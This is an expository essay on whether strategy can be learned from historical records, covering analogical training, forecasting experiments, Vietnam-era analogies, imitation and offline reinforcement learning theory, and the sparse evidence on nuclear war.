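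Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner (1999), in *Analogical Encoding Facilitates Knowledge Transfer in Negotiation*, gave business students two training cases that illustrated the same strategy. Students who drew an analogy between the cases were nearly three times as likely to use the strategy in their own negotiations as students who received the cases separately. Thompson, Gentner and Loewenstein (2000), in *Avoiding Missed Opportunities in Managerial Life*, gave students who studied the cases separately a more demanding task, advising the protagonist of each case. Students who compared the cases to find a common principle were again nearly three times as likely to apply it in face-to-face negotiations.

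*Analogical Learning in Negotiation Teams* (Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner, 2003) added a group with no training, and teams that analysed the two cases separately did no better than this group. The likely reason is that people remember a case by its surface details. Someone who reads about a shipping contract will think of it again when the subject is ships, but probably not when it is theatres. Comparing two cases with different details makes the reader notice what they share.

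This is awkward for staff colleges, because a staff ride usually covers a single campaign, and in a decision-forcing case officers give advice, much as students did in the less successful exercise. However, officers spend days on a campaign, far longer than the students spent on each case. Colleges could also easily pair campaigns, for example by studying one deep defence that held and another that broke. Comparison helps people learn other subjects besides negotiation. In 2013, Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn pooled 57 experiments, many on school subjects, and found an average gain of half a standard deviation, enough to move the median student to about the 69th percentile.

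It is less clear how far the result carries over to strategy. The researchers knew which strategy suited the test negotiation and had just taught it. An officer has studied dozens of lessons, several of which conflict, and must work out which one applies before anyone knows the answer.

Forecasting experiments come closer to this. In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) asked experts to predict the decisions people had made in eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between countries over river water. Experts relying on their own judgment were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. In an article the same year, Green and Armstrong reported that novices scored 29%. Other experts used structured analogies: they listed similar past conflicts, rated how similar each was and noted how it had ended. An administrator then derived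 the forecasts from their answers, so that the experts could not fit the analogies to a conclusion they already favoured. These forecasts were right 46% of the time.

The figure rose to 60% for experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. That fits the negotiation research, but these experts were in this group because of what they already knew, so part of the difference may come from the experts themselves. The 14-point gain for the whole group also rests on only eight conflicts, and two hundred more forecasts about the same eight would add little evidence on whether the method works for other conflicts.

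The method also depends heavily on who chooses the analogies. Green and Armstrong later applied it to what they called "the global warming alarm movement". Someone who describes the case as an alarm will look for other alarms to compare it with, so the label shapes much of the forecast. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2013), in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, liked the general approach but found the execution "disturbingly flawed".

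### An hour of training

The largest experiment avoided single analogies almost entirely. After American intelligence wrongly reported in 2002 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, the agency IARPA paid for research on better analysis, including four years of forecasting tournaments. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes the training that one competing team, the Good Judgment Project, gave its volunteers. The team randomly assigned forecasters to training or a control group. Each year the forecasters received 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date, and the researchers scored their probabilities against what happened.

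The training took less than an hour. Among other things, it taught people to start from a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in similar cases, and to adjust it as evidence arrived. It also covered averaging independent estimates and common biases in judging probability. Trained forecasters had Brier scores 6 to 11% better than the control group's in every year.

That is a modest gain. On a Brier scale from 0 to 1, a forecaster who always gives a 55% probability to what then happens scores about 0.20, and improving that by 10% means giving it about 57%. But evidence that training can reduce biases is generally weak, and *Better forecasting*, on Jason Collins's blog, calls this result a rare exception. The training also takes only an hour, compared with a year at a staff college.

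The analysis included only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a year, so if training affected who kept going, the groups were no longer fully comparable. The researchers also did not yet know which parts of the training helped. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The psychology of intelligence analysis*, found that accuracy in the tournament was also associated with cognitive ability, open-mindedness, political knowledge, working in a team and updating forecasts often, so training was one influence among several. The same kind of question is now used to test AI forecasters.

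### Korea and Munich in the Vietnam decision

Officials under pressure tend to start from a familiar past case rather than a base rate. By July 1965 South Vietnam was losing to communist forces, and President Lyndon Johnson had to decide whether to send a large American army. His advisers repeatedly cited Korea, where American troops had driven back an invasion from the North in 1950. Henry Cabot Lodge, who was about to return to Saigon as ambassador, compared hesitation over Vietnam to Western indolence at Munich. On 28 July Johnson announced that he was raising the American force from 75,000 to 125,000.

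Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, argues from interviews and declassified documents that historical analogies shaped American leaders' decision to fight in Vietnam, rather than just justifying it afterwards. Munich gave them a reason to fight but did not indicate how. Korea also gave them a reason, because it made the war look like outside aggression that American troops could defeat. It gave them a reason not to invade the North as well, because China had entered the Korean War when American forces approached its border. Johnson acted as someone guided by Korea would, sending troops and bombing gradually but not invading North Vietnam.

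This is good evidence that officials took the comparison seriously, but it is not conclusive. China bordered North Vietnam and had tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964, so Johnson had reason to be careful even if he had never thought about Korea.

Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that leaders learn too much from events they lived through, especially those with great consequences for their country, and notice what happened more than why. Dean Rusk, Johnson's secretary of state, had been the State Department's senior official for East Asia when the Korean War began in 1950. A 1981 experiment by Thomas Gilovich showed that superficial details can trigger comparisons with past events. Political science students read about an imaginary crisis in which a small country faced a hostile neighbour. Some versions included irrelevant details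 that recalled the Second World War, such as refugees fleeing in boxcars, while others recalled Vietnam, with refugees in small boats. Students who read the Second World War versions favoured stronger intervention.

Teaching officials to list the differences between cases may not be enough, since some had already done so by 1965. In October 1964 the under secretary of state, George Ball, wrote a long memorandum arguing against the Korean analogy. In Korea the United States had a United Nations mandate and a stable South Korean government whose soldiers were willing to fight, and the war had begun with an open invasion. South Vietnam had changed governments repeatedly and faced an insurgency with deep local roots. Ball preferred the comparison with France, which had lost its war in Vietnam at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. In June 1965 the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, sent Johnson a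 memorandum that listed the differences between the French and American positions and concluded that the French analogy was not useful.

So each man carefully examined the analogy he disliked, and Johnson saw both arguments before he sent the troops. The lists would have been more useful if Bundy had written the one on Korea, or if someone without a preference had written both, which is roughly the job of Green and Armstrong's administrator.

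Knowing more about Korea would not have been enough either. *From the Korean to the Vietnam Wars* (American Diplomacy, 2011) argues that officials had understood that war correctly, since the major communist powers did direct it, and that critics of the Vietnam War have overlooked this. The officials' mistake was to assume that Vietnam was the same kind of war. Record studied presidential decisions from Korea to Kosovo in *Making War, Thinking History* and judged the use of the Munich analogy in 1965 the worst misuse he found.

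Such misuse continued after Vietnam. FPRI (2016), a research institute in Philadelphia, describes how the First World War influenced the American response to the Balkan wars of the 1990s, how that response influenced the 2011 intervention in Libya, and how Libya then affected policy on Syria. At each step officials relied heavily on one earlier case.

But critics of analogies have their own selection problem, because they mostly study decisions that ended badly. During the Cuban missile crisis, Robert Kennedy compared a surprise air strike on the island to Pearl Harbor, which strengthened the case for a blockade. Few people cite that as a misuse of history, although the two situations differed greatly. We would need to know how often officials used analogies and how those decisions turned out before concluding that analogies do more harm than good.

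### Results on the battlefield and at the negotiating table

None of these experiments measured whether case teaching helps anyone win a battle or reach a better treaty. The Army offers testimony in support of staff rides. According to its guidance, reproduced by the National Park Service, officers who have taken part confirm the value of the exercise. The foreword to *The staff ride* (Robertson, 1987), the Army's original handbook, calls such rides a "unique and persuasive method" of conveying the lessons of the past. Participants can judge whether a ride was memorable, but they can't know how they would have commanded without it.

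Comparing graduates with other officers would not isolate the effect of the training, because armies send their most promising officers to staff college. Franz Halder came out of the German general staff, whose training other armies admired and copied, yet two weeks into the 1941 invasion he thought the Soviet Union was practically beaten. This is only one case, and the training may have prepared him very well for other parts of the job but not for judging an enemy's reserves.

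More recent work has turned to scores from exercises. Biggs and Anderson (2025) consider short written problems in *Using Tactical Decision Games as a Cognitive Assessment and Development Tool*. Officers study a situation and draft orders, which experts then debate. An army could assign officers to such games at random and see whether their orders improve. But the experts learned from many of the same cases, so a high score may mean only that the officer has come to agree with them.

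A mock battle against live opponents would be a better test. At the National Training Center in California, American brigades fight a resident force that plays the enemy, in about ten exercises a year. Suppose the Army trained half the brigades' staffs with paired historical cases, and this raised their chance of success from 50% to 60%. Researchers would need about 390 exercises in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the effect, and running them all would take nearly eighty years. They could run enough platoon exercises much sooner, but a platoon leader makes few of the decisions that staff rides are meant to teach.

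## Whether an imitator can outplay the people it learned from

An officer who learned to do exactly what past commanders did would repeat their mistakes as well. A model trained by behaviour cloning has the same problem. For each recorded choice *a* in a situation *s*, the training procedure checks how much probability the model gave to that choice. It then adjusts the model to make this sum as small as possible:

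*L* = −Σ log *p*(*a* | *s*)

The formula does not depend on whether the choice worked. A model that fitted Robert E. Lee's decisions at Gettysburg perfectly would order Pickett's Charge, which failed.

A perfect copy of one person cannot outplay that person. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the quality of the demonstrations as a performance "ceiling", and the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) notes that an imitator is not in general meant to outperform its expert. The argument for a ceiling is much weaker if the model learns from many people, or if the record also contains results.

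An imperfect imitator often does far worse than the people it learned from, because its errors compound. Suppose a model makes a mistake in 1% of its decisions, and each mistake leads to a situation that no demonstrator faced, where it plays badly for the rest of the episode. On average, it will play badly for about 2 decisions in an episode of 20 and about 7 in an episode of 40, because a longer episode gives it more chances to make a mistake and leaves more decisions afterwards. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that, without further assumptions, no imitation method can avoid losses that grow with the square of the episode's length.

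In robotics, a slightly misaligned grasp can start this process, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026). Engineers can then ask a person to show the robot what to do from there. They can't do the same for a model that imitates Bismarck, because they can't ask him how he would have handled a crisis that the model's diplomacy had created.

### Choosing the likeliest move

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) works out when a model can beat everyone it learned from. The paper scores each choice with a reward and defines transcendence as a model earning a higher average reward than the best single expert in its data.

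Plain imitation never achieves this if every expert is equally likely to have supplied the choice in each situation. A perfect imitator's probabilities are then the average of the experts' probabilities, so it plays as if it picked an expert at random before every move. With *k* experts, its average reward *R* is

*R*(model) = (1/*k*) × Σ *R*(expert) ≤ the best expert's *R*

because an average can't exceed its largest member. If three experts score 50, 60 and 70, the model scores 60.

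But a program can play a move more or less often than it predicts people would. A setting called the temperature, *τ*, usually raises each probability to the power 1/*τ* and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose one player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise blunders by moving a rook, while another finds it equally often but otherwise blunders by moving a bishop. The model trained on both gives the best move a probability of 40% and each blunder 30%. At a temperature of 1 it plays the best move 40% of the time, as the players do. At 0.1 it does so about 90% of the time, and close to 0 it nearly always does.

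An imitator that copies the most frequent move is in effect taking a vote, and the best move can win without a majority if the mistakes are spread thinly. If 20% of players choose it and the rest scatter evenly over 29 other moves, it gets about seven times as many votes as any other. Zhang and colleagues proved that a single expert is enough if the expert's mistakes are completely random, because the vote is then among that person's own choices. The method fails where most people make the same mistake. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) identifies situations where the best action is not the most frequent one as a source of loss for this kind of imitator.

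### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested this on about a billion human games played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. They trained models only on games between players below a certain skill rating. The models read the games as text, without a picture of the board or a list of the rules, and learned to predict the next character. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish, a standard chess program, set to three strengths. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

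| Highest rating in the training data | Result at a temperature near zero |
|---|---|
| 1000 | about 1500 |
| 1300 | about 1500 |
| 1500 | no better than its best sources |

A player 500 points stronger than an opponent can expect to score about 95% against them, so the gain for the first model is very large. (Elsewhere Zhang and colleagues put it at about 1450, which makes little difference.)

The improvement came mostly from a few positions. Low temperature raised the first model's chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak player may play reasonably until one serious blunder, and that other weak players would have blundered in different positions.

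Zhang and colleagues think the 1500 model failed because the players it learned from were too alike. In common positions the stronger players chose from a narrower range of moves, so they probably disagreed less, and a vote among them would correct fewer mistakes. A player rated 1000 may resemble a careless player rated 1500, but a player rated 1500 does not seem to resemble a careless player rated 2000. The player rated 2000 may know something that no player rated 1500 does. Zhang and colleagues say their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

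### Learning from specialists

People in the same profession often share misconceptions, so voting alone may not help. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe two other ways a model can beat its sources. They invented a world of fictional facts and had simulated experts write about it, so they could control exactly what each expert got wrong.

Voting worked well when the experts' errors were independent. After training on 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. It could also do well when errors were not independent, provided that experts wrote mostly about what they knew. Suppose a general is right about 90% of questions on land warfare and 50% of those on naval warfare, and an admiral is the reverse. Each averages 70%. If 90% of what people read about each subject comes from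 its specialist, a model that copies the mixture without taking a vote will be right 86% of the time. In the experiments, models reached nearly perfect accuracy with enough experts, even when each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts.

The other way, which was harder, is to combine facts that no single expert knew together. The model answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple guessing rules, and over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. These tests all involved recalling or combining facts, so they give little direct evidence about planning, and Abreu and colleagues say that their framework does not cover discovering new skills.

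A model can also try to judge how skilled each demonstrator is in each situation. In *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) did this from the recorded choices alone. Their method beat competing methods in 21 of 23 tests, which included chess and robot control, and they report that it can outperform even the best demonstrator.

### When the record includes who won

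The computer game StarCraft II is somewhat closer to war than chess is, because two players gather resources, build armies and fight over a map, each seeing only what is near their own units. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached a very high standard in 2019 by learning from human games and then playing many more itself. In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) asked how good a program could become without those extra games.

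Their dataset has 2.8 million episodes, one for each player in 1.4 million games by the top 22% of players on the game's official ladder, which amounts to more than 30 years of play. They first trained a model to imitate the players, then to predict from each position who would win. Their best agents used this prediction to favour choices that led to better positions, while staying close to what people did.

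These agents won at least 90% of their games against an earlier imitation agent from the AlphaStar project, but that agent had to play all three of the game's races, or sides, with one network. An older version, which had a separate network for each race and further training on the best games, was rated 1545, almost as high as the best new agent's 1578. The fairest comparison is probably with Mathieu and colleagues' own imitation agent, which used the same data and design. Its rating of 1380 implies that the best new agent would beat it about three times in four.

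Recorded outcomes helped, but the final AlphaStar, which had also learned from its own games, was rated 2968. With a gap that large, the best offline agent would be expected to win fewer than one game in a thousand against it. Mathieu and colleagues rated their agents against computer opponents, not against the people in the dataset, so their study does not show that any agent outplayed the people it learned from.

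Imitation can need a lot of data. A model trained on all 2.8 million episodes beat the game's strongest fair built-in opponent 84% of the time. Training on only the 65,000 episodes from the best players reduced that to 65%, and training on only the half of those that ended in victory reduced it to 51%. Training on everything and then briefly on the best players' wins worked best, at 89%. This may be a reason for staff colleges not to teach only from great commanders, although their students already know a lot about the world.

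Winning was a poor sign of skill by itself. Mathieu and colleagues point out that the winner of a game between two weak players would consistently lose to the loser of a game between two professionals. When they told a model during training which side had won, and then asked it to play like a winner, its play did not improve. Telling the models each player's rating gave more control over their play, because a rating summarised many earlier games. Most heads of government fight no more than two wars, which is too few to calculate a rating from.

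### Predicting people and planning against them

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, gives another argument against a ceiling. He argues that predicting what someone will write can take more skill than writing it. Anyone with a list of prime numbers can multiply two of them and write down the product followed by the two primes. Predicting the primes from the product alone requires factorising it, which is extremely hard for large numbers. Similarly, a journalist only has to record what happened, while a model that predicts the report has to forecast the event. By the same reasoning, a model that reads a general's plan in a history book and then predicts the next page has to judge whether the plan will work.

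A commenter on the post replied that we can infer very little about what a system will learn from what its training formula rewards. Another pointed out that a perfect predictor of human text would still write what a human would write, so a superhumanly manipulative message would count as a prediction error. Yudkowsky answered that he was only rebutting the claim that training on human text cannot make a model smarter than that text. That rebuttal seems right, because training keeps rewarding better predictions after a model reaches human level, but we would have to test whether a particular model gets that far.

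*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of Johannes Kepler, who found the laws of planetary motion in Tycho Brahe's observations when Brahe had not. But Brahe had measured the same few planets many times, and planets do not change their orbits in response to what people learn about them, whereas opponents in a war or negotiation can change their strategies.

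A program that can predict people still has to choose its own moves. Meta's Cicero, presented in Science in 2022, did both in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players bargain in private and then all move at once. Its developers trained it on tens of thousands of human games, including the players' messages, to predict what people would do and say. They then improved its planning through self-play, with a penalty for straying too far from human behaviour. Without that penalty, a program can settle into habits that make sense only among copies of itself, and human players will not ally with a partner they cannot understand.

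In 40 games of Diplomacy in an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. Learning from human data therefore did not limit it to the typical player's level. But its self-play relied on the game having exact rules, which real diplomacy lacks.

### What recorded statecraft can supply

To outplay the people it learned from, a model trained on historical decisions would need many demonstrators, including several who had faced much the same position. History has thousands of leaders, generals and envoys, but repeated positions are hard to find even in chess. When Zhang and colleagues sampled a million games, they found only about 3,000 positions with more than 100 recorded choices, almost none of them in the middle of the game. The models overcame this because chess positions resemble one another in ways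 that are clear from a billion games. The 95 interstate wars provide much less evidence of which resemblances matter, and Johnson's advisers could not agree on whether Vietnam was like Korea.

A meeting is often the closest thing to a vote on one position. If 11 advisers are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority will be right about 75% of the time. But on 16 October 1962, the first day of the Cuban missile crisis, most of Kennedy's advisers leaned towards an air strike. They were all using the same intelligence, which greatly underestimated the number of Soviet troops on the island and missed the short-range nuclear warheads already there. More advisers with the same briefing would not have corrected these errors.

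Whole professions can also be wrong together. In 1914 the general staffs of Germany, France, Russia and Austria-Hungary all planned to open the war by attacking, and most of their offensives failed within weeks with enormous casualties. A model that had learned from all four would have recommended an attack more confidently than any of them. But a model that makes the most common choice might well avoid a disaster caused by one leader's vanity or haste. Nobody knows what share of strategic failures come from such individual faults, and an imitator's usefulness depends heavily on that share.

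Outcomes are the weakest part of the record, partly because people dispute who won. Another reason is that governments prefer weaker opponents, so a model that learned to predict victory from wars would give strong states credit even for their bad choices. StarCraft's ladder reduces this problem by matching players of similar skill, so the winner has usually played better on the day.

These conditions are easier to meet for tactical decisions. A staff college could give 500 officers the same problem and record their orders, which would provide many demonstrators in one position. The most common order would probably contain fewer slips than a typical officer's, but it would also reflect whatever the college had taught all of them. Someone would have to try the order in combat, or at least in an exercise, to find out whether it was good.

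## What a record cannot show about options nobody tried

However many orders a staff college collects, none of them reveals what would have followed from an order that no officer gave. Coverage is the extent to which a record contains the situations and choices a learner needs to compare. Theorists of offline learning measure it with a ratio. For each choice *a* in each situation *s*, they divide how often a given plan would lead there by how often the record does, and keep the largest result:

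*C* = max [ *d*(plan)(*s*, *a*) / *d*(record)(*s*, *a*) ]

Suppose a plan calls for crossing a river at night in half of all episodes, while past commanders did so in one episode out of a hundred. The ratio of the plan's frequency to the commanders' is 50. If no commander ever crossed at night, the ratio is infinite.

For a learner with no opponent, the number of episodes needed grows in proportion to *C*, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). If *C* is infinite for the best plan, no method can guarantee a better result than the people in the record achieved. Earlier theory required the record to cover every possible plan, but theorists gradually reduced this to covering a single good one, as *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes.

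A learner that runs its own trials can improve its coverage. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) describes coverage as something a learner either builds by exploring, which has drawbacks, or inherits from whoever produced the data. Learning is active if the learner picks each trial based on earlier ones, and passive if it has to use data from choices someone else made in advance.

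### Ten decisions and a million episodes

*The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lee and colleagues, 2021) shows how much worse passive learning can be than active learning. Its proof uses a problem that works like a combination lock. Suppose the lock has ten steps with four options at each. One option leads to the next step and the other three to a dead end. Only someone who gets all ten steps right discovers whether the end holds a reward or a penalty.

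If a lock takes ten steps to open, with four options at each step and only one that works, people choosing at random will open it on average once in 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, attempts. A record of their attempts will therefore contain very few successes. An active learner can remember which option worked at each step and use it again, so it makes at most three wrong choices per step and opens the lock after no more than 30 failures. Thirty failed attempts are acceptable with a lock, but a strategist can't lose 30 wars to learn how to win one.

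The theorem extends this to problems with *A* actions, *S* states (situations the learner can tell apart) and *H* steps. In the worst case, a passive learner needs a number of episodes proportional to

*A*^min(*S* − 1, *H*) / *ε*²

where *ε* is how far short of the best possible result the learner may fall. With 4 actions, 10 decisions and at least 11 states, this is about a million before the error term, and tolerating an error of 0.1 multiplies it by 100. Doubling the number of decisions and states multiplies it by roughly another million. For active learning, Steier gives a worst-case number that grows as *S* × *A* × *H*³, so the same doubling raises it only sixteenfold.

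Random choice is the best way to collect passive data for the worst case. Armies follow doctrine instead, and if doctrine led commanders to take the necessary option only 10% of the time at each step, the million would become ten billion. Xiao and colleagues also proved that it does not help if the people in the record already performed nearly as well as possible, because the remaining improvement may depend on a sequence they almost never tried.

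War probably differs from this lock, for which 95 cases would be useless. The lock is hard because only one path leads to the end. Many sequences of decisions lead to a siege or to armistice talks, so history contains plenty of late stages even though it lacks most of the possible sequences. The exponent is also the smaller of *S* − 1 and *H*, so if the decisions in a war came down to four kinds of situation, the exponential part would be 4³, or 64, however long the war lasted. Finally, commanders study earlier wars before they choose, so the record doesn't quite fit the theorem's definition of passive.

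*A Tutorial* (2025) lists combinations of assumptions and whether a manageable amount of data is sufficient for learning under each. It is sufficient if rewards and the next situation depend linearly on a known set of features and the record covers one good plan. It can be insufficient, even if the record covers every plan, when the learner has only a family of formulas that is certain to include the correct value of every plan. So a strategist who has correctly identified force ratio, terrain and morale as the important factors may still be unable to learn how they work together.

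The historical record also tends to contain only one verdict for a whole war. Learning from such verdicts may be intractable when they are more complicated than a sum of each step's contribution, according to *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* Xiao and colleagues add that the promising results in offline learning almost always come from data generated by a slightly randomised version of a near-optimal player. Records of human StarCraft games are more realistic, but they still come from good players who faced the same few situations millions of times.

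### The payoff that nobody recorded

An opponent makes the coverage problem worse, even in a game where each player moves only once. In *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, Cui and Du (2022) constructed an example where each player has two options. The learner chooses a row to get a high payoff, while the opponent simultaneously chooses a column to keep it low.

| | Opponent plays *b*₁ | Opponent plays *b*₂ |
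|---|---|---|
| Learner plays *a*₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Learner plays *a*₂ | never observed | 0.75 |

Suppose the missing payoff is 0. Against *b*₁ the learner does better with *a*₁ (0.25) than with *a*₂ (0), and against *a*₁ the opponent does better with *b*₁ (0.25) than with *b*₂ (0.5). Neither gains by changing alone, so *a*₁ and *b*₁ form a Nash equilibrium. Now suppose the missing payoff is 1. Against *b*₂ the learner does better with *a*₂ (0.75) than with *a*₁ (0.5), and against *a*₂ the opponent does better with *b*₂ (0.75) than with *b*₁ (1). The equilibrium is now *a*₂ and *b*₂, so both players should switch actions.

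No number of further observations of the three recorded payoffs would help, because those payoffs are the same in both versions. If both players choose between their options by tossing a coin, each gets at most 0.125 less than it could have secured, whichever version is real. Cui and Du's proof implies that no choice of strategies keeps the players' combined shortfall below 0.25 in both versions.

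They also proved that, in general, a record needs data on every departure by either side from the equilibrium, meaning the learner's equilibrium strategy against everything the opponent might do, and the opponent's against everything the learner might do. Such data makes learning possible, and without all of it learning can fail no matter how large the record is. If each side has ten options and the equilibrium is a single pair of them, the record must cover 19 of the 100 combinations, but the learner does not know in advance which 19.

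A record of the best option can be enough for a single decision-maker, but Yan, Li and colleagues (2022) needed more for two-sided games in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games*. They reduced the amount of data required, so that it grew with the sum of the two sides' numbers of options rather than the product, but the data still had to cover the departures. According to *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026), this requirement also holds in games where both sides can lose, which makes it more relevant to politics.

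Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning Equilibria from Data* that in some games a model that imitates equilibrium players stays exploitable even after an infinite number of recorded games, and even if it knows the rules. Good players never reach positions that only a bad move leads to, so the imitator has no examples to follow when an opponent makes that move. Similarly, if a frontier is so well defended that nobody attacks it, its history contains no evidence about how the garrison would fight.

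*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) found the same problem in small grid games where two players race to a goal. The imitator remained exploitable, though less so when the record mixed several equilibria and so covered more positions. Freihaut and colleagues showed that the problem disappears if the learner can ask an expert what to do in positions it chooses. Asking experts could help an army plan for a kind of attack it has not seen recently, but only if there are experts on that kind of attack.

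### Wars that nuclear powers have not fought

Nobody is an expert on full-scale war between nuclear-armed states, because there has never been one. The United States used nuclear weapons against Japan, which had none. Soviet and Chinese troops fought in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought at Kargil in 1999, a year after both countries had tested nuclear weapons. Both conflicts stayed near the border, and nobody used a nuclear weapon.

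Deterrence theory explains the absence of such wars by saying that leaders expected them to be catastrophic and avoided them. If so, successful deterrence leaves no cases to show how such a war would go. As with other threats, it is also hard to tell whether the weapons prevented a war or nobody meant to start one.

Statistical models can produce extreme estimates for a group with no recorded wars. A 2009 study by Robert Rauchhaus implied that two nuclear-armed states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than other pairs. Bell and Miller (2013) replicated it and traced the size of the effect to a computational error. Such errors are easy to make because, in a standard model of war, the best-fitting estimate for a group that has never fought is infinitely negative, so any finite number depends on where the software stopped calculating.

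Bell and Miller used different methods in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* and concluded that nuclear pairs were not significantly less likely to fight wars. They pointed out that these states had other reasons for peace, including distance and the cost of a conventional war between great powers. A rough calculation supports them. The nine nuclear-armed states form 36 pairs, with about 1,500 pair-years in total. Pairs of states in general fight about one war per 35,000 pair-years, counting each war once, so at the average rate the nuclear pairs would have fought about 0.04 wars. Even at ten times that rate, they would have had a two-in-three chance of fighting none. But the United States and the Soviet Union were much more hostile than ordinary pairs, so their peace is better evidence for deterrence than this calculation implies, although it is evidence from only one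 pair.

Scholars have since disputed Bell and Miller's findings too, partly because the answer changes with the pairs of states they include.

The long absence of nuclear war is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The Soviet Union first tested a nuclear weapon 77 years ago. If the risk of nuclear war had been 3.8% a year since then, there would still have been a 5% chance of getting this far without one. A risk that high would make war more likely than not within 18 years. The record is therefore compatible with deterrence being almost perfectly reliable, but it does not quite rule out that deterrence is very dangerous.

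### Theory and similar cases as substitutes

Strategists can use theory to estimate the payoff of an option nobody tried, and the estimate need not be precise. In Cui and Du's game, the learner only has to know whether the missing payoff is above or below 0.25. If it is above, *a*₂ is better whatever the opponent does, so a rough theory that put the payoff near 0.6 would be enough for the learner to choose *a*₂.

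Theory is most reliable when people have tested its parts separately. Governments have tested more than two thousand nuclear warheads, so physicists know a great deal about what one would do to a city. But no test bears directly on whether leaders would stop after the first few explosions.

*Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) presents a formal model in which an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons dramatically reduces the probability of conventional war, presumably because both sides are more afraid of where a war would lead. Other strategists have long worried that the same incentive could turn a crisis into a nuclear war. Both could be right, since first-strike incentives might make wars rarer but much worse. Trager uses a new dataset of nuclear-armed states to test the effect on how often states fight, but no dataset can test how much worse the wars would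 be.

Similar cases are the other obvious substitute. King and Zeng (2007), in *When Can History Be Our Guide?*, explain when they work. Suppose we know how much foreign aid countries receive after one natural disaster in a year and after three. We can estimate the amount after two fairly safely, because it probably lies near the other two figures. An estimate for four disasters is much less certain, because we have no data beyond three. King and Zeng illustrate this with a straight line and a curve that fit the same data almost equally well but diverge enormously beyond it. The usual confidence intervals do not reflect this uncertainty, because they assume the chosen formula is correct.

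In "The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals", Gary King and Langche Zeng proved that the further a question lies from the data, the more its answer can depend on the choice of formula. They also found that the main causal conclusion of a study of United Nations peacebuilding rested on comparisons too far from the recorded cases to be reliable under any method.

The Cuban missile crisis, the Sino-Soviet border fighting of 1969 and the Kargil war all stopped well short of full-scale nuclear war, so predicting the course of one from these cases means extrapolating. They are good evidence about how leaders behave while they can still back down, but poor evidence about what happens once they no longer can.

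Similar cases are more useful for conflicts that nuclear-armed states do fight. In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) argue that earlier research gave mixed results because it overlooked indirect conflicts. When they included these, they found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were significantly more likely than other pairs to take part in them. Indirect conflicts have happened often enough to be counted, but the states that chose to build nuclear weapons may have been more likely to compete this way even without them.

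### The price of caution

Offline learning methods often handle gaps pessimistically, by subtracting a penalty from each choice's estimated value. The penalty halves when the number of observations quadruples. Cui and Du's algorithm does this separately for each player. When choosing for the learner, it treats the missing payoff as 0 and recommends *a*₁, which guarantees at least 0.25. When choosing for the opponent, it treats the same payoff as 1 and recommends *b*₂, which concedes at most 0.75.

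Two players who follow this advice get a payoff of 0.5 every time. They also never play the missing combination, so the gap in the record remains. If the missing payoff is really 1, the learner could have guaranteed 0.75 by playing *a*₂, and caution has reduced that guarantee by two-thirds. This loss may be worth accepting. With nuclear war, the unknown outcome is so likely to be terrible that the loss from avoiding it is small by comparison.

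Caution is harder to apply when no choice is familiar. Steier advises against using a plan learned from a record with poor coverage until more data is available, but governments in a crisis usually have to act, and waiting is itself a choice. In October 1962 Kennedy could have bombed the missile sites in Cuba, blockaded the island or accepted the missiles. Nobody had bombed or blockaded a rival superpower's nuclear missiles before, but accepting them had a precedent because the Soviet Union was already putting up with American missiles in Turkey. A rule of avoiding untried options would therefore have led Kennedy to leave the missiles in Cuba, and no case in the record shows whether that would have turned out better or worse than the blockade he chose.

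## What language models have learned about strategy from text

Kennedy's advisers debated bombing Cuba without knowing how it would turn out. The recorded deliberations of his committee come to about 260,000 words (Payne 2026, *AI Arms and Influence*). A dataset of crises reduces the same events to one entry, with a date, the countries involved and an outcome. The transcripts also contain the options Kennedy rejected, how the advisers thought the Soviet Union would respond to each, and why they disagreed.

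Other kinds of writing also contain information missing from the tables. Field manuals explain how an army plans to fight, and memoirs describe coups that the plotters called off. Scholars publish competing interpretations of the same crisis, and theorists like Fearon work out what governments would do in situations that may never have arisen. Fiction describes conspiracies in detail, but the novelist decides whether they succeed, so a successful coup in a thriller is no evidence that it would work in reality.

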